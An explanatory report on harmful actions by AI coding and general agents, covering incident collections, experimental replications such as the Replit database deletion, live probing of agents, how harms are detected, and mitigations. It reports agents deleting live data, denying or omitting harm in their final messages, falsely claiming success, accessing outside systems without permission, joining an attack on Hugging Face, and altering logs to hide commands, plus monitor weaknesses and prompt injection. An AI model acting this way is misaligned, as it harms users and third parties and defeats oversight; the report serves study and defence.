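They then analysed the consequences in the first two groups, 207 reports in all. Among the reports that made clear whether and when the user noticed, 83% of users noticed at once, 10% noticed later and 8% never noticed. Among those that made clear what happened to the data, 40% of the losses were unrecoverable, 29% took considerable effort to repair and 31% were easy to undo. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened.

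The 83% figure almost certainly overstates how quickly people notice failures, because a user who never notices a failure can't report it. For example, suppose users notice 400 of 1,000 harmful deletions at once, 200 later and 400 never. If they report 10% of the first group and 5% of the second, there will be 50 reports, and 80% of them will describe harm noticed at once, even though users noticed only 40% of all the deletions that quickly. The 8% who stayed unaware are in the study only because security researchers reported their cases, which typically involved silent theft of passwords or keys.

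The 40% could also be too high. People have more reason to complain publicly when they can't get their files back, and they often do so before they have tried every way to recover them. Lemkin and Crane both described losses that looked permanent at first, but they later recovered their data. Replacing a leaked password, by contrast, does not undo the leak.

The study also examined why existing protections failed. The model contributed to the failure in 168 of the 290 reports and the software around it in 218, with many reports involving both. In 77 reports, the software restricted its own file tools, but the agent could still read or change the files through a general command line. A firm that relies on this restriction may wrongly think a file is safe.

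Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, reviewed 185 research papers and collected failures in ordinary use, only from GitHub issues. They gathered 16,586 issues from the official pages of 13 AI coding models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, which left 789, and human readers confirmed 547 of these. The confirmed failures are 3.3% of all the issues gathered, but those issues are complaints and feature requests, so this figure, like the registry's 24%, doesn't measure how often agents fail.

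The researchers rated 326 of the 547 failures as high or critical on a five-point scale. Data loss occurred in 170 and a security breach in 101. More than 65% arose while an agent was fixing a bug or setting something up, but that may be because developers use agents most for those jobs.

One of these issues concerned overspending rather than lost files. A developer asked Claude Code to set up cloud services for a small set of development data, and the agent chose a database for large companies that cost $375 a month. The services worked, so nothing looked wrong until six months later, when the developer received a $2,400 bill for services that should have cost about $30. This kind of harm can be measured to the dollar, but users have to check the bill to notice it.

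### Rules, checks and interests

The four collections differ in what they admit, how the researchers checked it and who did the work.

| Collection | What it admits | How the researchers checked it | Where they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent-related events, including demonstrations and reported weaknesses | A source and a quotation for each record, and a second reviewer who could see the first person's labels | Anaconda, a software company |
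| Wang and colleagues | Agent actions that did harm or achieved an attacker's goal | AI models compared each report with the most detailed source, and an author checked the labels of 30 | Texas A&M University |
| Zhong and colleagues | Misuse of files, including weaknesses without demonstrated harm | People labelled 100 reports, an agent labelled all 290, and people reviewed the results | University of Wisconsin–Madison, Microsoft Research and Iowa State University |
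| Al Hasan and Biswas | Safety failures in ordinary use, from GitHub issues | Trained readers confirmed each one and settled disagreements by discussion | Case Western Reserve University |

Wang and colleagues' check is the best suited to disputed cases because a report can fail it. They corrected 76 records, found two other reports that were contradicted by their sources, and left seven unconfirmed. Of the 199 eligible incidents, 29 are still supported only by news stories. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a quotation proves only that a source made a claim. Their rules allow a news report to support a record at medium confidence when the original source is unavailable, so the Swedish case might have qualified on its first morning.

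GitHub issues come directly from the people affected, but those people may blame an agent for their own mistake, and the tool's maker often hasn't confirmed their account. Al Hasan and Biswas found almost perfect agreement among their readers on how to label two sets of issues, one of 30 and one of 39, but this doesn't show that the complaints were accurate.

The researchers also have different commercial interests. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, so it benefits if agents look dangerous. They nevertheless warn repeatedly against reading their figures as failure rates, the misreading that would help sales most. Zhong and colleagues propose a file system that would let users undo an agent's changes, and their finding that current protections fail supports the case for it. One of them works at Microsoft, which makes one of the agents they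 studied.

The totals can't be added together because the collections overlap. The Replit deletion is in both the registry and Wang and colleagues' catalogue, and both studies of user complaints draw on GitHub issues about some of the same tools. All four collections show agents destroying data while doing ordinary work, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their sources were independent.

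## Rebuilding incidents to test their causes

News reports of an agent's failure usually give the outcome and someone's explanation of it. The Replit deletion has several explanations. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated summary of news coverage, blames the agent for ignoring explicit instructions. It also calls the data loss permanent, although Replit recovered the data. A headline listed by the AI Incident Database quotes the agent's confession to "a catastrophic error in judgment". Wang and colleagues focus on the use of the same database for development and the live site.

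These explanations call for different remedies, such as a more obedient model or a separate database. A single event can't show which remedy would have worked, because nobody saw what the agent would have done under other conditions. Asking the agent doesn't help much. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash ended 77 of 136 harmful sessions with a message that omitted or denied the harm.

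Their project, ROGUE-AI, tests reported causes by experiment. They described it in November 2026 in a preprint, a paper released before peer review.

### From a report to an experiment

ROGUE-AI first restates a report as a claim with five parts: a task, an environment, a hazard in that environment, an action by the agent and the resulting harm. It then builds two offline copies of the environment. One contains the hazard, and the other is a matched control that lacks only the hazard. Agents do the same task several times in each copy. For a given model, the effect of the hazard is

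P(harm | hazard set) − P(harm | hazard removed).

The experimenter decides whether the hazard, such as a shared database, is present. Comparing real firms with and without shared databases would be less informative, because a firm that shares its database may be careless in other ways too. If a model did harm in six of ten sessions with the hazard and one of ten without it, the hazard's estimated effect would be a 50 percentage point increase in the rate of harm.

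The estimate is valid only if an agent can reach the harm in the first copy, no agent can cause it in the control, and the copies differ in nothing else. To check this, a program runs a deliberately reckless script in both copies and compares their files, tools and instructions. If the builder adds pressure or a hint that the report doesn't mention, the experiment could measure a real effect other than the one in the report. So each part of the claim must match a sentence in the report, and an ordinary way of doing the task must lead to the hazard.

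AI agents do most of the building, and a model from a different company reviews each build. After each session, code rather than a model determines whether harm occurred by inspecting what is left, such as files, database rows, account balances and sent mail.

### The Replit replication

In the rebuilt Replit case, a user asks the agent to fix a broken search for executives in a demo application. The system prompt, the model's standing instructions, includes a code freeze. A project file documents that the test and live versions share a database. The automated tests recreate the table of executives, so an agent that runs them to check its fix deletes 1,206 live records. In the control, the tests create their table in a temporary database.

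Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Wang and colleagues use Fisher's exact test to compare such counts. If seven of 15 sessions lost data with the shared database and none of 15 did without it, the test gives a probability of about 0.3% that chance alone would put all seven losses in the shared-database group. The shared database is therefore very likely a cause.

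Ignored instructions may also be a cause. The code freeze was in force in both copies, so it can't explain the difference between them, but an agent that stopped to ask would have lost nothing in either. Two commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6-sol and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, each asked for permission and kept the records in all three of its sessions.

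"About half" is an average over models that behaved very differently. GPT-5.6-luna, another OpenAI model, kept the records in all 66 of its sessions, including 60 repeats. In the researchers' own agent program, GPT-5.6-sol kept them in all three sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two of three. So most of the losses probably came from the other two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

When none of n sessions causes harm, the Wilson method used in the paper puts the upper 95% bound on the harm rate at 3.84/(n + 3.84), close to the earlier 3/n rule. The bound is about 20% for 15 sessions and about 5% for GPT-5.6-luna's 66 sessions, but 56% for three sessions in a commercial product. The commercial agents' results therefore show that they can ask for permission, but there are too few sessions to show that they do so reliably.

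### What the replications found

Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents and tested five models from four companies on them, usually three times in each condition. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions.

The researchers also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications, but they counted a replication as reproduced if even one session caused harm. The five current models reproduced the harm in 57 of the 108 replications. For 32 of these, the difference from the control was statistically significant after a correction for testing many replications at once.

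The researchers then retried the 51 incidents they had not reproduced. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of them without any changes to the setup, so those reports describe mistakes that current models may no longer make. The researchers reproduced another 16 after revisions, such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a product detail missing from the first build. The total of 96 out of 108 (89%) shows that most of the reported failures are possible for some model. The 57 incidents reproduced initially are a better guide to which failures current models still repeat.

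Every session outside the controls contained a hazard, but only 20 of Tarnfield's 2,000 tasks did, so none of these percentages is a failure rate for ordinary work.

The cause of an incident greatly affected the harm rate. The table gives the share of sessions with harm when the hazard was present.

| Model | All replications | No attacker | Prompt injection | Malicious or altered tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
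| GPT-5.6-luna | 18% | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 25% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 29% | 28% | 67% |

All five models did more harm without an attacker than under prompt injection, though for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was one point. Defences that look for injected instructions will find none in an ordinary accident. But the models did the most harm when someone had installed a tool or package that was malicious or had changed after approval, so attackers don't matter less in general.

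Prompt injection may also look weaker here because companies have had time to respond to the published attacks. Twelve replications reproduced attacks on real products, and in the first runs the five models did harm in only two of 180 sessions. After eight of these replications were revised, the older GPT-4.1-mini still failed in five.

The choice of model mattered less than the situation. Differences between replications accounted for 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models for 2%. All five models failed in 18 replications, and none did in 51. A firm that replaces its model but keeps the same shared database may therefore gain little. Newer models may still help. On 63 replications, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five older models. However, Anthropic's safety filter blocked the hazard condition of 30 other replications,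 so the newer model's harm rate on those is unknown.

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests began using a message board that nobody had assigned to them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang and colleagues rebuilt only the first step, the use of the message board, with 70 agents in separate containers. Half couldn't finish their task because another agent had received their decryption key. When a settings file listed a message board, 11 of these 35 posted requests for help. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted.

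In another run, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted despite an explicit rule against messaging other agents. That run also included a sentence about scoring, which may have encouraged them. The agents with keys never opened the board, so the rebuilt group coordinated far less successfully than the real one.

### Warnings, safe methods and confirmation

The researchers changed one thing at a time to find out why agents took the harmful step. Each model repeated the seven to 11 replications in which it had failed most often, so the harm rates below are much higher than the overall rates. The tests of rules and safe methods used only the replications that contained them.

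| Change | Sessions with harm, range over five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85% to 98% |
| Neutral note after each tool output | 83% to 98% |
| Note stating the hazard | 58% to 82% |
| Note of the same length as the neutral one, stating the hazard and its consequence | 2% to 62% |
| User's message repeats the rule | 67% to 80% |
| Safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67% to 100% |
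| Safe method named in the task | 17% to 60% |

The neutral note tested whether any interruption would make an agent more careful. It had almost no effect, so the content of the warning must have reduced the harm. In the Replit case, the full warning said that running the tests would drop the live database. Claude Sonnet 4.6 benefited most from such warnings, with harm in one of 40 sessions.

Only a person or program that has already identified a hazard can warn of it. At Tarnfield, either programmer could have written a warning. Someone who knows enough to write one could usually remove the hazard instead, which is safer, so warnings are most useful for hazards that a firm can't remove quickly.

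The researchers stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the harmful step, made various changes, and had the same model choose again. At least one change halved the harm in 118 sessions. The most common causes of the harm were that the task had asked or pressed for the step (63 sessions) and that the agent had never seen the hazard (53); some sessions had both. In 42 sessions, nearly all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash or Gemini 3.5 Flash, no change halved the harm, not even a warning right before the step.

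With user confirmation, none of the five models caused harm in any of its 27 sessions. However, the user was simulated and approved only actions that the task called for, whereas many real users approve requests without close review. The result therefore shows the best case for confirmation, in which somebody reads every request.

Confirmation may also leave work unfinished. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation. Because the two groups of sessions cover different replications, neither result reliably estimates confirmation's effect on task completion.

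Automatic checks on tools, such as spending caps and lists of forbidden commands, limited harm to 3.6% of sessions across the models. The share rose to 28% in variants where the agent could do the same harmful thing in a form the check didn't detect. Data-flow tracking, which follows where information came from and restricts where it can go, did better, with harm in none of its ordinary sessions and in three of 62 sessions with such variants.

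### How far a rebuilt incident can be trusted

The researchers based the replications on published incidents and, within each type, preferred the best-documented cases, which may have clearer causes than the rest. Reports rarely include the model's version, its instructions or the conversation before the harmful step. The researchers filled gaps with neutral defaults and reconstructed the mechanism where a report gave none.

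These choices affect the results. A second AI builder recreated 11 incidents from their records without seeing the first versions. The two sets had similar overall harm rates, but in five of the 11 cases the incident repeated in one version and not the other. Each version had only about three sessions with the hazard, so chance explains some of the disagreement. The average over many replications is therefore more reliable than any single result.

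Seven of the reproduced replications, including five of the 32 with significant results, also lack a control that differs only in the hazard. In some of these, the control removed both the hazard and the route to the harm, so part of the measured effect may come from the faulty control.

The environments are much simpler than a company's systems, and the median session lasted three to 12 turns. The researchers also ran ten replications of destructive actions in Codex and Claude Code. Harm occurred in three of 30 sessions with each tool, about as often as with the same models in the researchers' own program. All of that harm came from one case, in which the agent copied empty placeholders for files stored online and then deleted the originals. This result offers some reassurance about the test program, but it covers only one kind of work.

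A failed replication doesn't show that the agent was blameless. No model reproduced the cloud version of the AWS outage attributed to Amazon's Kiro, even after revisions. The public reports describe the deletion but little of what led to it, so the experiment can't settle the dispute between Amazon and the newspaper's sources. A successful replication shows that a cause can produce the harm with today's models, but not that it did so in the original incident. Other researchers can check the work, because the team has released its code, replications and session logs.

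### Probing live agents

Replication also requires a reported incident. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that nobody had reported yet. They set up six OpenClaw agents, each with its own virtual machine, lasting memory, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents as ordinary users or tried to make them fail.

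The paper describes 11 cases of failure and five in which the agents resisted. Agents often obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed private information and took drastic action over small problems. In several cases an agent reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise. Agents also passed unsafe practices to one another, though in one case an agent warned another about a suspicious request and both became more cautious.

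Shapira and colleagues attribute many of these failures to agents having no reliable way to tell whom they serve and whose instructions to follow. They expect better engineering to fix some failures, but regard prompt injection as a deeper problem because a model receives instructions and data as the same kind of text.

The study was not designed to estimate failure rates. One example is enough to show that a weakness exists, but researchers trying to break an agent will find more weaknesses than ordinary colleagues would. Futurism's *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster* notes that OpenClaw's documentation assumes a single trusted operator, so the experiment partly tested a use that OpenClaw's makers warn against. Firms may still connect such an agent to a shared mailbox or chat channel, as Tarnfield did.

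The agents were also less independent than the title suggests. People initiated most of their actions, and the agents usually asked for detailed instructions even when told to act alone. Infobae's *Agentes de caos* (2026) corrected a viral post claiming that the study had shown agents spontaneously developing Machiavellian behaviour.

Open-ended probing can reveal failures that depend on memory, long running times or several people giving instructions. According to Infobae, two of the agents kept a pointless conversation going for nine days, which a session of a dozen turns could not have shown. But the researchers improvised and had no matched controls, so they can't say how often a failure would recur or which part of the set-up caused it. They also can't repeat exactly the same test on the next model, as a developer can with ROGUE-AI for between $0.54 and $47.

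*Agents of Chaos* describes an agent that claimed to have deleted a confidential email that was still in the mailbox. The agent had no tool for deleting email. To test whether the missing tool caused the false report, researchers could give the same request many times to agents with and without a deletion tool, and count how often each group falsely claimed to have deleted the email.

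## How harm by agents is detected, and by whom

Agents sometimes omit or deny the harm they have done, so their own reports are unreliable. The user may notice the harm, an automatic monitor may flag it, someone may find it later in the logs, or an outsider may report it. Each of these routes misses different harms.

### What users notice

Users quickly notice when an agent doesn't give them what they asked for, but they may not notice when it harms somebody else. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, recount an ABC News report about an Australian who asked his agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent discovered that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, and it removed the first person on the list. The user found out straight away and told the agent to reverse this, but it couldn't. If he had checked only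 his own position, he would have seen that he was now third and thought the agent had done well.

Users are also unlikely to notice a copied file, because the original is still there, or a wrong number that looks plausible.

Sometimes users find a fault that the developer's tests missed. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and the chatbot began to flatter people and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. A week later, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that its usual tests had looked good and that users in a small A/B test had seemed to like the update. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release. Users soon began posting examples of the flattery, and OpenAI started withdrawing the update on 28 April.

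The chatbot's flattery may partly explain its good trial results, since people often enjoy being flattered in a single conversation. The fault became obvious when many users compared their conversations in public. They could see the evidence directly because a chatbot produces only the text they read, whereas an agent's mistake may be in a file that nobody opens for months.

### Alerts and false alarms

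An automatic monitor checks an agent's actions as they happen, so it can sometimes stop harm before it occurs. Its main difficulty is that harmful actions are rare. Suppose a firm's agents take 100,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 1,000 false alarms, so even if the monitor catches all ten harmful actions, only about 1% of its alerts are real. At two minutes per alert, a person would need nearly 34 hours to review them all.

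More generally, if h is the share of actions that are harmful, d the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and f its false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is dh / (dh + f(1 − h)). Because h is only 0.0001 here, reducing false alarms helps the reviewer far more than improving the catch rate. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 100 false alarms, and 9% of the alerts would be real. But a firm that reaches this rate by making the monitor less sensitive may lose some of the real alerts. If the new setting misses four of the ten harmful actions, the reviewer's job is much easier, but the reviewer gets no alert for those four.

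It may be better to monitor fewer actions. If all ten harmful actions are among 2,000 that can change live data, the original monitor would raise about 20 false alarms on that group, and a third of its alerts would be real. The reviewer would then have time to read each alert properly, instead of skimming as people do with approval prompts. But this monitor would miss an agent that only reads confidential data.

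Monitors can also have weaknesses that their owners don't know about. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. METR found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about. If a firm's monitor raises no alerts for a year, the firm can't tell from that alone whether its agents behaved well or the monitor missed something.

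### Who found the cases disclosed in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had accessed other organisations' systems without permission. The agents were being tested or trained, and at least some lacked the safeguards of the companies' public products. The cases therefore don't show how often agents in ordinary use do this, but they are good evidence about how it is detected.

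| Case | What the agents were doing | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Security tests at OpenAI | Hugging Face found the break-in, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents |
| Three organisations reached by Claude models | Security tests | Anthropic, in a later review |
| Australian Medicare portal | Training and evaluation at OpenAI | OpenAI, in a later review |
| Several Indian organisations | Research and evaluation | The developers, in later reviews |
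| Gym waiting list | Ordinary use | The user |

OpenAI had signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Lu and Bengio, one of its teams saw in late May that agents were communicating with one another and reaching the internet without permission, but didn't recognise the wider risk. In early July the agents' heavy activity stopped a shared service from working. OpenAI rebuilt the service and continued the tests, much as the staff in Chicago had kept replacing the Therac-20's fuses.

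The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and *Fortune*'s coverage. OpenAI's security monitoring led to a wider investigation on 19 July, and the next day the company concluded that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days, while OpenAI took about seven weeks from the first signs to understand what its agents were doing. The attack involved some 700 agents, which made it easier to notice than a single agent reading a file would be.

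Anthropic found its three cases by reviewing old records. The agents' instructions described the tests as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines connected. Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that the tests dated back to April, so some of the access may have gone undetected for about three months. In one case, an older model recognised that its target was probably real but continued. A monitor that read the agents' recorded reasoning might have caught this at the time.

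The Medicare case has the best-documented timeline, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) confirms that the agent was in internal training and evaluation. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its agents' earlier activity, had recorded the Medicare case by 12 August, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September.

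OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the access and at least another 29 to tell the agency. The company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The agency's systems had detected nothing, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government's investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

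The first notice was also incomplete. OpenAI said in the email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords. In its statement of 28 September, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company said that the model had retrieved some credentials. An organisation that receives such a notice should change its passwords even if the company reports no evidence of access.

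The Indian cases became public on 15 October, when the government's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory. AI developers had told CERT-In that agents under research and evaluation had reached live systems and read business records, including personal data. None of the affected organisations had noticed the access, and in every case the developer had found it in an internal review, according to Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems*. CERT-In named neither the developers nor the organisations, but an unnamed official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

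The agents had used passwords and connection settings that organisations had left exposed, for example in public code. *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (Aryan, 2026) quotes Rajesh Chhabra of Acronis, who said that such access sets off no security alarms. Acronis sells security products, but his explanation is plausible because a login with a valid password shows no obvious sign of misuse.

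These cases can't show how often organisations notice an intruding agent, because CERT-In was describing cases that developers had volunteered. An organisation that spotted an agent and blocked it might have reported an ordinary break-in without learning that an AI developer's test was responsible. If neither the organisation nor the developer noticed an intrusion, nobody would have reported it. CERT-In also didn't disclose how many organisations or records were involved, as Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* points out. The official who spoke to The Indian Express said the damage was limited because the developers had raised the alarm in time, but outsiders can't check that without more detail.

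### What a later review can miss

Reviewers can search old logs for a pattern that nobody knew to look for at the time, so one discovery can lead to others. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to discover the Medicare case and activity at three other Australian public bodies. But a review comes too late to prevent the harm, and it depends on the right records, which few developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they kept.

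The amount of material is another obstacle. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", far more than people could read. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

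Logs can also be wrong. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's agents had developed ways to make a log show a different command from the one they had run, and that about 7% of the agents examined had tried this on a small scale. They suggest sending a copy of each action through a one-way channel to a separate monitor that the agent can't question or alter. The monitor could compare what the agent recorded with what it did. Even firms that don't expect deception would benefit, since an agent that can delete an ordinary folder might delete its own log by accident.

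### Reports from outsiders

Outsiders can notice effects that a deployer can't see or isn't looking for. A customer who receives somebody else's address knows immediately that something went wrong, though she may assume an employee made the mistake. For her complaint to help, she has to reach someone at the firm who will take her seriously.

Even an email from OpenAI went unseen by Services Australia's security staff for almost 36 hours. It arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The minister responsible said that staff checked the inbox only once a day and that it was prone to hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. Staff can miss a real report among hoaxes, just as they can miss a real alert among a monitor's false alarms. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the case nine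 days after the email arrived.

Some outsiders deliberately look for failures. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about using public information to detect AI systems that are out of human control. They identified the conversations with AI systems that users post online as one of the most promising sources. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already documented hundreds of incidents from such posts. The experts recommended looking for agents that do far more than a task requires or use sophisticated methods for a trivial goal, a description that probably fits the gym agent.

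This approach depends on a user noticing something odd and posting about it. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that public information can't reveal a loss of control in real time or with high confidence, because much of the best evidence is in private logs. Agents that run entirely on a firm's own machines leave even fewer public traces. Outsiders may also repeat a disputed account. Bollinger and colleagues present the AWS outage as a clear case of an agent deciding to delete a live system, although Amazon attributes it to misconfigured access controls.

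Government agencies can also do their own searches. CERT-In found criminals using AI agents against Indian organisations, and reported that the time between first access and final damage had fallen from days to a few hours. A team that checks its inbox once a day might therefore read the warning after the damage was done.

### Harm that no single organisation can see

Suppose 500 firms rent the same agent and each gives it 2,000 tasks a year. In one task out of 10,000, the agent sends a document to the wrong customer. That makes about 100 misdirected documents a year across all the firms, or an average of 0.2 per firm. If the errors are independent, about 409 firms will have none, 82 will have one, and nine will have two or more. Even if every firm notices every error, hardly any will have reason to suspect the agent rather than bad luck, though somebody who could see all 100 errors would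 suspect it quickly.

In other cases each organisation has a different part of the evidence. The Indian Express describes agents that were using information supplied by an American company when they reached the systems of an IT firm in Noida that did backend work for the company. The AI developer could see that its agents had got in, but may not have known whose systems they were or who was allowed to use them. The Noida firm may have seen only a normal login. The American company, whose information connected the agents to the firm, might have seen nothing.

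A developer may be unable to tell whether anything went wrong without asking the organization whose systems its agents accessed. In one of the Australian cases, agents found an exposed key and used it to retrieve survey statistics from a Victorian health agency. OpenAI said it was unclear how much of this the agency had meant to make accessible, because that depended on the agency's policies.

Harm can also come from how agents at different firms interact. In the case of Tarnfield's miscounted bearings, neither firm's log would contain an obvious error. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, argues that some failures of this kind are beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls.

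Bollinger and colleagues divide deployments by how much common governance the agents have. If one organisation governs every agent, it can monitor all of them and combine the logs. If several organisations share a platform under agreed rules, those rules could require each of them to keep compatible records. On the open internet, no central authority can make such a rule, so monitoring would depend on voluntary cooperation, governments, or companies that handle traffic for many agents. Bollinger and colleagues favour monitoring at the cloud providers that run the most capable models, because most agents have to send requests to one of a few such providers. A provider could notice unusual traffic, but it wouldn't know whether, for example, an agent's order for bearings was correct.

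Shared monitoring would need records and common definitions that are often missing. Two organisations can match their records of the same event only if both note which agent acted, on whose behalf and exactly when. Accounts of the Medicare access differ even on the date, with some giving 18 June and others 19 June, probably because of time zones. The organisations would also have to agree on what counts as an incident or a near miss, and report how many tasks their agents did, before anyone could compare their results.

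Somebody must also receive the records and have the staff to investigate them. Lu and Bengio propose that trusted organisations collect evidence in a common format and combine it across countries, while protecting confidential information. Bollinger and colleagues want an international monitoring body independent of AI developers, with long-term funding from outside the industry. Both proposals are sensible but largely untried. Bollinger and colleagues describe their methods as exploratory and not yet validated on real incidents. A smaller trial could start with one kind of failure, such as misdirected documents, and test whether pooled reports reveal a faulty update sooner than each firm's own records do.

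### The privacy cost of better logs

A full log of an agent's work contains much of what the agent has read. At Tarnfield that includes customers' names, addresses and complaints. A thief or a curious employee with permission to search the log could find all of it in one place. Logs can also expose the people who work with agents. Bollinger and colleagues argue that detecting some failures requires monitoring how people respond to an agent, because operators review its output less critically as it proves useful. An employer could use the same records to judge how fast each clerk works.

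A firm can detect some failures without keeping all this. A log of only the time, the account, the command and the database it affected would have been enough to explain Tarnfield's lost orders. It would not show that the agent had put one customer's address into a reply to another customer. To detect that, the firm has to keep the text of the reply for somebody to read, or have a program check the text before discarding it. Using a program would let the firm store less personal data, but the program can only check for problems somebody has already thought of.

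How long a firm keeps its logs also matters. CERT-In recommends at least 180 days, according to NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says*. If Services Australia had kept its logs for only 30 days, the relevant entries would have been deleted almost two months before OpenAI's email arrived. But at 2,000 tasks a year, Tarnfield would hold the full text of nearly 1,000 tasks at any time if it kept everything for 180 days, compared with about 160 if it kept everything for 30 days.

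Tarnfield could reasonably keep the short record of every action for 180 days and delete the full text after 30, except where an action had triggered an alert or a complaint. It could store both where the agent can't change them, and require a second person's approval to read the text. If a customer complained in October about a letter sent in June, though, the firm could confirm that the agent had sent it but not what it said. That loss is probably acceptable for ordinary correspondence. For refunds or contracts, where the firm may need to prove what its agent agreed to, keeping the text would make more sense.

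## What organisations change after a failure

After a failure, an organisation can remove the agent's permission to take the harmful action, require a check before the action, make the harm reversible (for example, by keeping backups), or tell the agent not to do it again. Removing the permission works whatever the model does. A check works only if the person or program doing it recognises the danger, a backup helps only if somebody can restore it, and an instruction works only if the model follows it.

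Tarnfield's agent was repairing the site's search when it ran tests that erase the order table. An old settings file pointed the tests at the live shop, so they wiped the live orders. Each row below changes one thing about that setup and keeps the task the same.

| Change | What happens when the agent runs the tests | Live orders |
|---|---|---|
| Separate test database | The tests erase and rebuild made-up orders | Safe |
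| Read-only access to the live database | The database rejects the erase command and the tests fail | Safe |
| Approval prompt | The programmer can refuse | Safe if he reads the request |
| Automatic check | A checking program may block the command | Safe if the program can tell what the tests would erase |
| Delayed deletion | The table disappears from the shop but stays in storage for a week | Lost, then restored in full |
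| Nightly backup | The tests erase the table | Lost, then restored except for that day's orders |
| Written rule to check the settings first | The agent may or may not follow the rule | Safe if it does |

The separate database is the best choice for this task because it also lets the agent finish testing its repair. But Tarnfield could set it up only once somebody knew that the tests and the shop shared a database. Read-only access would have protected the orders from hazards nobody had found yet, though an agent with only that access couldn't issue refunds.

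### Removing the power to do harm

Security specialists call the general principle least privilege, which means giving an account only the access its current task needs. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) describes it as one of the clearest areas of agreement among guidelines for agents. It recommends that permissions change with the task, so Tarnfield's agent would gain write access to the orders while it issued a refund and lose it afterwards. It also recommends giving each agent its own identity instead of an employee's login, so that logs show whether the agent or the employee acted.

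A sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent that can't reach the internet but can edit system files might switch the connection back on. Developers can build these restrictions and cloud companies can supply isolated machines, but the deployer decides which passwords the agent can access.

Restricting what agents can do has the best experimental support. In a reconstruction of the Replit case, no agent wiped the live records once the tests had their own database. Anthropic describes sandboxes, one such restriction, as safe but demanding to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any job that needs the network weakens the isolation.

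### Excess authority that nobody records

Organisations may not narrow an agent's permissions until something goes wrong, partly because their records leave out excess permissions that have done no harm. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) compares these permissions with ordinary software flaws. The CVE list gives each publicly known flaw in a product a number, so security teams can track the flaw until they install the fix. An agent with excess permissions has no such number, because every product involved may be working as its maker intended.

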